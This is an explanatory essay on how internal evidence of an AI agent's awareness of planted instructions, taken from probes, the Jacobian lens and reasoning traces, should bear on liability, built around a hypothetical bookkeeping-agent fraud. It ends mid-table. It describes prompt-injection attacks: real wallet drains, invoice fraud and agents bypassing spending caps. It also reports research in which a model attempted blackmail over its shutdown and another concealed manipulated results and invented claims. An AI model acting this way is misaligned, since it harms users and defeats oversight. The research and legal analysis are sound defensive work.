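# How internal evidence of what an AI agent knew should bear on liability

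## Planted instructions and the parties who may be liable

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can read a mailbox, query a database, send a message or make a payment with little human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) likens earlier language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act on a user's behalf. Much of what an agent reads comes from people it does not work for, and some of them write instructions into the material, hoping the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and people have already lost money to it.

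Researchers have also begun to study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while this happens. A pattern in them can indicate that the agent has just read a planted instruction, even when the agent goes on to obey it. A lawyer who sees a recording of that pattern may want to argue that the agent knew the instruction was planted. But whether the agent knew and whether the companies behind it should be liable are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

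### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Everything an agent needs for a task arrives in that one sequence: the rules of the company that made the model, the instructions of the business that runs it, the user's request, and the contents of each email or web page as the agent opens it. Labels mark where each part comes from, but they are also part of the input, and no built-in mechanism prevents the model from acting on mislabeled text.

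David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack by marking which parts of a query are data, which the database engine will then never execute. Developers can train a language model to prefer genuine instructions over text that merely looks like instructions, or mark off untrusted passages, but the model itself has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully stop prompt injection, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Researchers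 at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, likewise argued in 2026 that nobody can repair the flaw at the level of the model.

An injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and instead writes something that the system will later process. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV addressed to the software that will score it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as any text returned by a tool that attempts to give the agent a task the user never gave it. A note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting is an instruction, but it does not count as an injection because it is not meant to give the agent a task. Ordinary business mail contains many such notes, so an agent cannot protect itself just by distrusting instructions.

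### The intended order of authority

Since the architecture does not separate instructions from data, developers try to train the separation in. They give the model a ranking of sources and reward it for following the higher source when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, set out the company's ranking: system messages come first, then developer messages, then user messages, and last tool messages, which carry whatever a search, a file or a mailbox returns. (OpenAI's "developer" is the customer who builds an application on the model. In discussions of liability that customer is usually the deployer, and the developer is the company that made the model.)

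Guo and colleagues also state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the sources from the highest down, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th source would accept. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Each instruction narrows the choices left open by those above it, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no choice. Taken literally, this rule gives weaker protection than it appears to. If the model is instructed to process the day's invoices and an email asks for a change of bank details, the model can do both, so it follows the email.

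OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, closes that gap by giving tool outputs and quoted text no authority, rather than the lowest rank. The model should ignore instructions found there unless a source with authority has delegated authority to that text. The exception matters in practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on an internal company page, which an attacker has since altered. OpenAI intends the assistant to stop and ask the user before changing anything. A business that tells its agent to keep supplier records up to date from incoming mail has arguably delegated some authority to that mail too, but how much is unclear.

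Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position, using terms from agency law. Anthropic wants its model Claude to give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should treat instructions from any other source as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. Anthropic adds that the principals do not form a strict hierarchy, since users have some entitlements that operators cannot override.

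All of this describes what the companies intend, and OpenAI concedes in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on thousands of artificial conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked sources, while a second model generated new attacks during training. Across 16 benchmarks, the model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to its defences, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still succeeded. The trained model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can try new ones. Adding more sources gives a model more to learn. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference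 Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of authority, which requires a model to learn which level prevails in each of ten pairs.

### Injection in deployed products

Researchers have found this weakness in commercial products. In one demonstration that Kale and Vishwanath cite, a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything.

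Another case involved an actual theft. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a stranger's message on X in May 2026 led two AI systems, xAI's chatbot Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot, to transfer $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency out of a wallet linked to Grok. It is hard to say whose agent was acting. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder said the wallet had no administrator at xAI and was controlled entirely through Grok's X account. About 80% of the money came back, and the rest was in dispute.

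Attackers have since turned to payments more generally. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October 2026, the email security firm Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign that had added injections aimed at agents reading the victims' mail. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that when researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, nine bypassed the user's policies to lift spending caps.

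### The bookkeeping case

A bookkeeping firm pays bills for its clients. It runs an agent on a developer's model, and the agent reads the firm's mail, maintains supplier records and pays invoices when they are due. A stranger emails the firm with instructions for the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent makes the change and pays $200,000 of a client's money to the stranger. No employee looks at the email or the payment until the money is gone.

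Afterwards, an expert examines activations recorded during the run and finds a strong exposure signal, the pattern that predicts an agent has just read an injected instruction. The reasoning trace, the text the model wrote to itself before acting, does not mention any such instruction. Anyone who read only the trace would conclude that the agent had handled a routine update.

The stranger needed only an email address to do this. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can place text where the agent will read it but cannot change the agent's instructions or code. The internal evidence is also realistic. Dong and colleagues studied eight open models and found that strong internal signals of exposure to planted instructions can occur together with unsafe actions. They call this a "knowledge–action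 gap", though "knowledge" is an engineering term here and no legal ruling supports that use. How much a strong signal proves is also unsettled, since Kale and Vishwanath found that the usual detectors react to a good deal of harmless text.

This case is harder than ordinary hacking because suppliers do change banks and write to their customers to say so. The stranger may request nothing that a real supplier wouldn't. The stranger has no authority to make the request, but the model has to infer authority from a stream of text that does not enforce it.

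### Who might have to pay

The developer trained the model, and so determined how reliably it keeps to the order of authority. The deployer, here the bookkeeping firm, connected a mailbox that anyone could write to with a tool that moves money, and decided whether a person had to confirm new bank details first. David C quotes a rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, the agent could have read the stranger's email but could not have acted on it. The attacker, who wrote the email and took the money, is clearly liable. But if nobody can find the attacker, the defrauded client must recover from the developer or the firm, or bear the loss.

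Kolt calls this a "many hands" problem, and includes the users of agents as well as those who design and deploy them. In the bookkeeping case, the firm is both deployer and user. The companies' descriptions of their own roles do not resolve the problem. Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude", and writes on the same page that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms by accepting its usage policies. A court could accept both statements and still have to decide who owes the client 200,000 dollars.

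The client might also try to recover the money from a bank. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, discusses a nearly identical case, in which a very small business's agent pays a doctored invoice. British rules offer two ways to get the money back. Banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but a customer can consent in advance, and a bank will argue that the business did so when it gave the agent power to pay. Banks must also reimburse certain customers whom a fraudster has deceived into making a payment, but the rules do not make clear whether this applies when the fraudster deceives software. Both arguments depend on what the customer agreed to or believed, and neither involves the agent's activations.

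No legal system now treats an AI agent as a person that a client can sue or a court can punish, although Kolt notes that some scholars propose holding agents directly accountable under certain conditions. For now, an agent's internal states can therefore matter only to the liability of people and companies. Kolt warns that if liability depends on culpability, those who design and operate agents will point to the agent's autonomy to excuse themselves, and that a naive use of agency law could even reward operators for exercising less control. A recording that appears to show that the agent recognised the fraud and paid anyway would support that defence. Kolt prefers to ask which party could have prevented the harm and which has the means to compensate for it.

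### Three questions to keep apart

Engineers have to determine what the agent registered, because that is a question about a computation. What each company knew depends on its employees, its records, and the legal rules that decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The conduct relevant to what each company should have done mostly took place before the email arrived, when the developer was training and testing the model and the firm was deciding what the agent could do unsupervised.

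An agent's internal evidence may not match what people at the companies knew. In the bookkeeping case, the agent registered something about the email, but nobody at either company had heard of it. Conversely, a deployer may have read every official warning about prompt injection and then run an agent whose activations show no trace of the attack. A firm that lets an unverified email redirect $200,000 may have been careless regardless of what happened inside the model.

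How much a recording of the agent's activations matters depends on the kind of liability. Strict liability makes a party pay for a certain kind of harm however careful it was, so the client can win without showing that anyone knew anything, and the recording mainly helps to establish what happened. Negligence makes a party pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Here the recording may point to a precaution, since a company might have been able to monitor the same signal that an expert can read afterwards. A crime requiring knowledge calls for proof that the accused was aware of the facts that made the act criminal. For the recording to supply that proof, a signal in the agent's activations would have to count as awareness on the part of someone the state can put on trial.

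## What it means for an agent to represent an instruction as untrusted

Whether a signal in an agent's activations could count as anyone's awareness depends partly on what kind of signal it is. "The agent knew the instruction was planted" can mean at least five things, and each needs a different experiment to test it:

1. Someone who can see the activations can tell from them that the agent has just read a planted instruction.
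2. The activations represent the text as coming from a particular source, such as the user or a tool.
3. The activations hold a suspicion in a form that the agent could put into words or reason with.
4. The reasoning trace states the suspicion.
5. The suspicion affects what the agent does.

An agent can fit some of these descriptions and not others. It can write that an email looks like an attack and then follow its instructions. It can also contain an internal signal that a researcher can easily read but that doesn't affect anything the agent writes or does.

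### Reading exposure from activations

The exposure signal in the bookkeeping case comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. At a given layer of the model and a given position in the text, the activations form a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w · h + b

It then turns the total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from many runs and label each set y = 1 if the agent had just read a planted instruction and y = 0 if it had not. They then adjust w and b to make the average of

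−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, which penalises confident mistakes most. The model itself does not change. The labels come from the researchers, and so does the concept of an injection. The probe finds whatever pattern in the activations goes with the labels.

Dong and colleagues trained probes like this on eight open models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters and the largest, Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank account, an office mailbox and calendar, a messaging workspace and a travel-planning service, with attack text planted in the data that the tools return. At each of the agent's turns, the researchers recorded its activations just before it produced its first word. They labelled the turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained attack text, whether or not the agent then obeyed it. The agent encountered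 attack text only when it opened an item containing it, so the same runs also supplied many unexposed turns.

The strictest test used 16 combinations of environment, attack wording and system instructions, and the probes had seen none of those elements in training. The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen exposed turn gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unexposed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979, while untrained probes pointing in random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The trained probes' scores slightly overstate their performance, because for each model they come from the layer that did best on this same test. Probes trained on narrower data also scored well. On GLM-5.2, a probe trained on a single combination reached 0.944,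 and on Qwen3-8B, a probe trained only on English runs reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of the benchmark.

For these models and this benchmark, someone with access to the activations can tell quite reliably that the agent has just read an injection. It is less clear what the agent itself has registered, because the probe for Qwen3-8B worked about as well when Qwen3-8B merely read transcripts that other models had produced. This could help a company that cannot see inside the model it rents, but a high score obtained this way is evidence about the email rather than the agent that paid the money.

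The signal also appears early in a model's training. Dong and colleagues ran the same test on the base versions of two models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The probes reached 0.964 and 0.945, although nobody had yet trained these models to rank a user above a tool result. Detecting that a bank statement suddenly contains orders to its reader helps a model predict text, because the orders change what is likely to come next. The model can do this without representing the orders as unauthorised. The training data for recent base models presumably also includes a good deal about prompt injection, so a richer concept is possible, but the probe result can be explained without one.

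To find out what their probes detected, the researchers wrote 128 candidate descriptions of the situation, 32 of them unrelated to injection, and put each one to the model as a two-option question at the start of its reasoning. They used the probability the model assigned to "yes, this is so" to measure how far it accepted the description. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options, to cancel any preference for the first answer. They scored each description as √(αγ), where α is the strength of the correlation between the model's acceptance and the probe's output, and γ is how well acceptance alone predicted exposure, measured by AUROC rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

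The description "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked first in none of the eight models, and its rank varied from 3 to 87. In two of the Qwen models, the top description was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", which would also be true of a harmless email ending "please reply by Friday". In GPT-oss-20B, the top description was that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions, which is much closer to suspicion. Some of the gaps were small. For Kimi-K3, the top description scored 0.706 and "Prompt-injection risk is present" scored 0.673. These results don't show that the models lack the concept of an injection. But an exposure signal evidently tracks different things in different models, so an expert explaining a high score to a court would have to study the specific model.

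### Where the text seems to come from

An agent that follows a stranger's instruction may have represented the text as the stranger's, as the input labels it, but ignored which sources take priority. It may instead have represented the text as the user's. Earlier studies found that moving an instruction from one source to another often did not change a model's output, but output alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

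Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to separate the effect of a message's marker from the effect of how the message reads. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for this, because a user's message both carries the user's marker and reads like something a user would write, and a probe could learn either. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside five markers in turn: system message, user message, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. The words were identical each time, so a probe that learned to tell the five apart could only be using the markers' effect on the activations.

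They then applied these probes to 200 real conversations. When they marked the users' messages as tool output, the probes should no longer have classified them as user text. But across four models, the average probability that the text came from the user stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability that it came from a tool never exceeded 20%. The probes had learned nothing about style, so the model itself must represent a user's style and the user's marker in much the same way. In this test, style had more effect than the marker.

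The researchers then tested how this related to attacks. They wrote 212 framings of one fixed command to send a secret file to an outsider, hid them in web pages, and had an agent summarise the pages. They measured how strongly the agent's activations represented the command as the user's, using only the words of the command itself. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Framings that explicitly claimed the user had written the command produced the highest readings. Even among those framings, attacks with higher readings succeeded more often, so the probe provided information that a person could not have got from reading the web page.

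Ye and colleagues conclude that this confusion about sources is why prompt injection works. Their best causal evidence comes from a related attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. When they rewrote that text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's readings fell too. But they changed the text rather than the activations, and rewriting a passage changes many things about it, so the experiment cannot show that the representation of the source caused the agent to obey. The role-probe results also come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish sources better.

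If the finding applies to a particular agent, it counts against the claim that the agent knew the instruction came from a stranger. Similarly, we would normally say that an employee who acts on a forged letter from the boss has been deceived.

### A suspicion the agent could report

People act on a lot of information that they cannot report. Patients with blindsight, for example, can guess an object's location better than chance while reporting no awareness of seeing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, mentions this condition and looks for a similar division in the company's Claude models, between what a model only processes and what it could put into words. The paper takes no position on whether the models experience anything.

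Its main tool is the Jacobian lens. Take the activations h at some layer ℓ and position t, and consider how a small change in them would alter the model's final layer, at that position and at later ones. For small changes the answer is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian. In any single text, the matrix partly reflects the use that the model happens to be making of the information there, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts:

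J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

They then applied this average to the activations they wanted to read:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and norm and softmax put the results on a standard scale. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Unlike with a probe, nobody has to choose the concept in advance, but the lens shows only single vocabulary items, so a person has to connect "prompt" with "injection".

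The lens also shows why a successful probe is not evidence that a model had a suspicion it could report. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each candidate into the part the lens picks up and the remainder. The part the lens picks up accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. But when they swapped that part for another item's, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe can draw on the whole representation, including the roughly nine-tenths that has little effect on what the model reports.

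The paper describes an apparent prompt injection during a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. The auditor returned fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these claims in its answer and instead reported invented progress in interpretability. At a position inside the fabricated results, the top words from the lens included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the top words included "honest", "truth" and "disclosure". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports that "injection"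 and "fake" appear when Claude reads manipulated search results.

This is the best published evidence that a model can hold an unspoken suspicion of an injection in a form it could report. It differs from the bookkeeping case in that Opus 4.5 did not obey anything and the fabricated results, as the paper describes them, contained false news and no task. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model's suspicion led it to leave the results out. That is plausible, but they report no experiment on this case that removed the suspicion to see whether the answer changed.

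Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues treat the ability to report something as the working sign of conscious access in people, which is why the lens interests neuroscientists. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also commenting there, reproduced several of the findings on an open model, though his tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. The Opus 4.5 case impressed him because he would not have thought of prompt injection as an explanation himself. But he considers the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and expects it to produce many false positives.

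A model may not report a suspicion when asked, even if it is able to. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept such as "death" directly to a model's activations while it processed one message, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had done this. (They call this concept injection, but it involves no planted text.) The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had added nothing. Yet a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens showed a clear "yes" forming inside the model and fading in the last few layers. When the researchers first gave the model a document explaining how it might detect such changes, the probability of a "yes" rose to 39.9%, with false alarms at 0.8%. On another model, the same document made the answers less accurate. If the bookkeeping firm later asks its agent whether it noticed anything odd about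 the email, a "no" will be weak evidence that it didn't.

### What the agent writes and what it does

A reasoning trace is easier to use as evidence because anyone can read it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. They gave another model, GPT-5.4, the agent's reasoning and next action from each turn and had it sort the turns into three groups.

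| What happened in the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but the agent made no effective defence | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning never considered the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| The reasoning rejected the instruction and the action did not advance it | 140 | 22.1% |

"Recognised" here means only that GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning to have stated the risk. The largest group includes turns in which the agent carried out or prepared the attacker's task, but also other turns. The turns came from a small model facing the attacks it handled worst, so 47.0% is not a general rate. Qwen3-8B and GLM-5.2 both had strong exposure signals, but across all the runs in which an injection surfaced, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2.

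The knowledge–action gap is clearest in an experiment where the researchers had a model rewrite attack texts repeatedly and kept those that took over the agent. The probes had never seen these texts but still reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B to predict whether an attack would eventually succeed reached only 0.825 to 0.891. The activations at a single turn indicate what the agent has just read more reliably than what it will eventually do.

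An agent may follow an untrusted instruction even after stating the danger in writing. Dong and colleagues reduced the gap considerably by inserting a written warning into the agent's reasoning whenever the probe fired, but some attacks still got through. In one run, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file containing a landlord's notice, which included a request to redirect a recurring payment. The agent's reasoning described this request as a side task that it must not carry out, but its next action went against this. The example closely resembles the bookkeeping case, and it would look damning to anyone who assumed that the written reasoning controlled the payment.

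The absence of any stated suspicion in a trace also proves little. Of the turns from runs in which the attack eventually failed, fewer than half (47.8%) showed an explicit defensive judgment together with a safe action. The agent often avoided the attack without writing down why. The bookkeeping agent's trace did not mention the planted instruction, which would put it among the 30.9% if the same judge had sorted it. The agent may still have suspected the instruction without writing that down.

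### Whether the suspicion makes a difference

To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see what else changes. A probe reading is not enough because a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

The researchers tested this with swaps. The Jacobian lens associates each word with a direction in the activations, h. To swap two words, they measure how far h extends along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of h unchanged. If V holds the two directions, c the two amounts, and c′ the same amounts in the opposite order, then h becomes h + V(c′ − c).

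In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the models use some of what the lens reveals, though many swaps failed.

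A second test is more relevant to agents. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The lens had shown "Spanish" at similar rates in all of these tasks. The model used that representation to report the language or reason about it, but didn't need it for routine tasks.

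The lens could therefore show "fake" and "injection" while an agent reads an email, and the agent might still update the supplier's record by a process that doesn't draw on either word. Updating records from emails is routine work for a bookkeeping agent. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the representations their lens can read.

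The researchers tested a related suspicion, that a scenario is fake, but did not perform a swap on an injection. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with its activations unchanged, and in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for those words and related ones. The suspicion that the scenario was fake had apparently helped restrain the model.

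Nanda suggests instead that removing those words changes the model's behavior by making it less likely to write them, since what a model writes affects what it does next. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test did fall from 71% to 3%. On his account, the model's suspicion may still have affected its behavior, but mainly through the written reasoning.

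Dong and colleagues' probe research also suggests that the exposure signal helps when a model connects it to planning. In the three models that attackers fooled least often, the top description of the signal was about the risk that planted instructions were influencing the agent's planned response, or that the agent was about to follow them. Attacks succeeded against those models 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. The link to planning remains a hypothesis because the comparison covers only eight models, which also differ in many other ways.

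### Two experts and one recording

Suppose the defrauded client and the bookkeeping firm each hire an expert to analyse the same run. The client's expert applies an exposure probe just before the agent responds to the email and gets a very high score. The firm's expert applies a role probe to the words of the email and finds that the activations represented them as the user's. The client's expert says that the agent registered the attack, while the firm's expert says that the attack fooled the agent.

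Both measurements could be correct, because they come from different positions in the text and concern different properties. An agent can register that a tool result contains a directive about how it should respond and also represent that directive as the user's. In that case, the exposure probe is evidence that the agent's activations distinguished the email from ordinary mail, but not that the agent took the email to be unauthorised. The role probe is evidence that it did not.

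The role probe might equally give a low reading. The agent's job includes acting on suppliers' emails, so a stranger who poses as a supplier does not need to sound like the firm's bookkeeper. The agent could correctly represent the email as a message from outside and still pay. A low reading would undermine the defence that the agent mistook the stranger for its user, but it would not show that the agent suspected fraud.

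It also matters when the signal is measured. The agent changed the bank details soon after reading the email, but may have made the payment days later. Dong and colleagues found that the signal can persist while an agent reasons but weakens once the agent has written its next tool call. A strong signal when the email arrived therefore doesn't show that the signal was still strong when the agent made the payment.

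To support the claim that the agent suspected fraud, the client's expert would need a tool like the Jacobian lens to show words of suspicion in the agent's processing of the email, and preferably also a rerun in which the agent, when asked, said the email looked wrong. To show that the suspicion mattered, the expert would have to rerun the agent with the suspicion removed or strengthened and see whether its behaviour changed. But a suspicion with much influence over the payment would usually have stopped the payment, so the runs that end in a lawsuit will mostly be those in which the agent had no suspicion or had one that barely affected what it did.

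The exception would be a suspicion that affected something other than the payment. Opus 4.5 was apparently suspicious of the fabricated results and left them out of its answer. A bookkeeping agent might pay the stranger and leave the email out of its daily report to the firm. If the agent mentioned the email after the expert removed the suspicion, the recording would be evidence that the suspicion had led it to conceal the email from its own user.

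## How far internal readings can serve as proof

Dong and colleagues' exposure probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.93 on all eight models. AUROC only measures how well a classifier separates two particular sets of examples. If the exposed and unexposed turns also differed in some way unrelated to the injection, a probe could score well by detecting that difference instead. A lawyer who presented the figure to a jury as if it were the accuracy of a laboratory test could therefore mislead them.

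### What a probe may be detecting

Kale and Vishwanath showed in October 2026 that this happens. The usual tests take both exposed and unexposed turns from runs that contain an attack. Exposed turns therefore tend to come at certain points in the conversation. They also tend to follow longer tool results, because the injection adds text.

The researchers trained a classifier on seven numbers that anyone could get by counting, without looking inside the model, such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the latest tool result was. It reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had seen in training and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, while the probes scored 0.97–1.00. A classifier using only the four numbers that described position in the conversation scored 0.80–0.86.

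They then held the position fixed and varied only what the agent had just read. They took attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Dong and colleagues used, and paired each with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also wrote harmless look-alikes, which kept the attack's formatting and its claim to come from the user but contained only a notice, for example that a meeting had moved to Friday. Other versions contained a plain instruction to a human reader, or the attacker's request without the attack's formatting. They also trained new probes on data that included clean twins and look-alikes as unexposed examples.

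The table shows how often each kind of probe flagged each version, as a median across six open models. A flag means the probe gave a probability above 0.5.

| What the agent had just read | Standard probe, seen applications | Matched training, seen applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
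| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The standard probes detected something about the injection, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in seen applications. But at the default threshold they flagged four out of five conversations that contained no injection. Most of the improvement came from the training data. When the researchers trained their own classifier on the standard data, it still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes.

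Even the better figures may not hold for a real mailbox. Each AgentDojo application reuses a single attacker account, so a probe may partly have learned to recognise an account number or email address. Kale and Vishwanath also did not test attacks using text written to make the activations look harmless, although other researchers have shown that such attacks are possible.

### What a positive reading is worth

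A court needs to know how much a positive reading should change its mind. The standard way to express this is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the probe flags text when there is an injection with how often it does so when there isn't:

odds after the reading = odds before × P(flag | injection) / P(flag | no injection)

For the standard probe in seen applications, the ratio is 98/80, or about 1.2. If the court started at even odds, a positive reading would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to 55%. With matched training, the ratio is 96/17, or about 5.6, and the probability would rise to 85%. These calculations use medians across models, so they illustrate the method and do not describe any particular probe.

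The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation. The bookkeeping firm would argue that the email looked like an ordinary business instruction, not that it was missing. Against harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, the standard probe's ratio is only 98/90, which raises a 50% probability to 52%. The better probe's ratio is 96/33, which raises it to 74%. A fairer comparison would be a real supplier's email saying that it has changed banks, but Kale and Vishwanath have no figure for that.

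An expert could reply that the probe's score was far above the 0.5 threshold. That is a good reply if clean conversations rarely score as high, but this varies greatly between models. When the researchers set the threshold so that the standard probe flagged only 5% of clean twins, it caught 90% of attacks on gpt-oss-20b and 7% on Qwen3.5-9B, which gives likelihood ratios of 18 and 1.4. A reading described as "higher than 95% of clean conversations" would therefore raise a 50% probability of an attack to 95% for gpt-oss-20b and 58% for Qwen3.5-9B.

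Low readings are also hard to interpret. If an attack was initially as likely as not, a negative result from the better probe lowers its probability to about 5% in applications seen in training. In new applications, the probability falls only to 31%, because the probe misses 42% of plain-text attacks there. A bookkeeping firm's own system would usually count as a new application.

All of this is about whether an injection was present, which is rarely in dispute because the stranger's email is in the firm's mailbox, where anyone can read it. Kale and Vishwanath found that a simple classifier that counted words in the latest tool result distinguished attacks from matching clean examples about as well as their best probe did. Their labels, like those of Dong and colleagues, record only what the agent had read. An 85% probability that there was an injection therefore doesn't establish how likely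 it is that the agent treated the instruction as untrusted.

A reading could help prove an injection if the original text is gone, for instance because the attacker has since changed a web page. Companies may have such readings on file, since Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. But a flag in a monitoring log is weak evidence unless the error rate is very low. Kale and Vishwanath modelled a stream of tool outputs in which 1%, or 10,000 per million, contained attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 315,000 outputs per million and the better one 74,000, so at most about 3% of the standard probe's flags and 14% of the better probe's would be correct.

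### Signals in attacks that succeed

Whether the agent suspected anything is a different question, and tests that pool successful and failed attacks can give a misleading answer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared internal signals in the two groups. The study adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and gave each model 2,000 prompts containing attacks and 1,000 harmless ones. A separate model judged that Qwen had materially followed the planted instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

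The first three methods are the Jacobian lens, a role probe and Dong and colleagues' exposure probe. The fourth, PIShield, is a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones at the last position before the response. The fifth, Attention Tracker, measures how much the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text) shifts from the user's task to the outside content. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating attacks from the harmless prompts.

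| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
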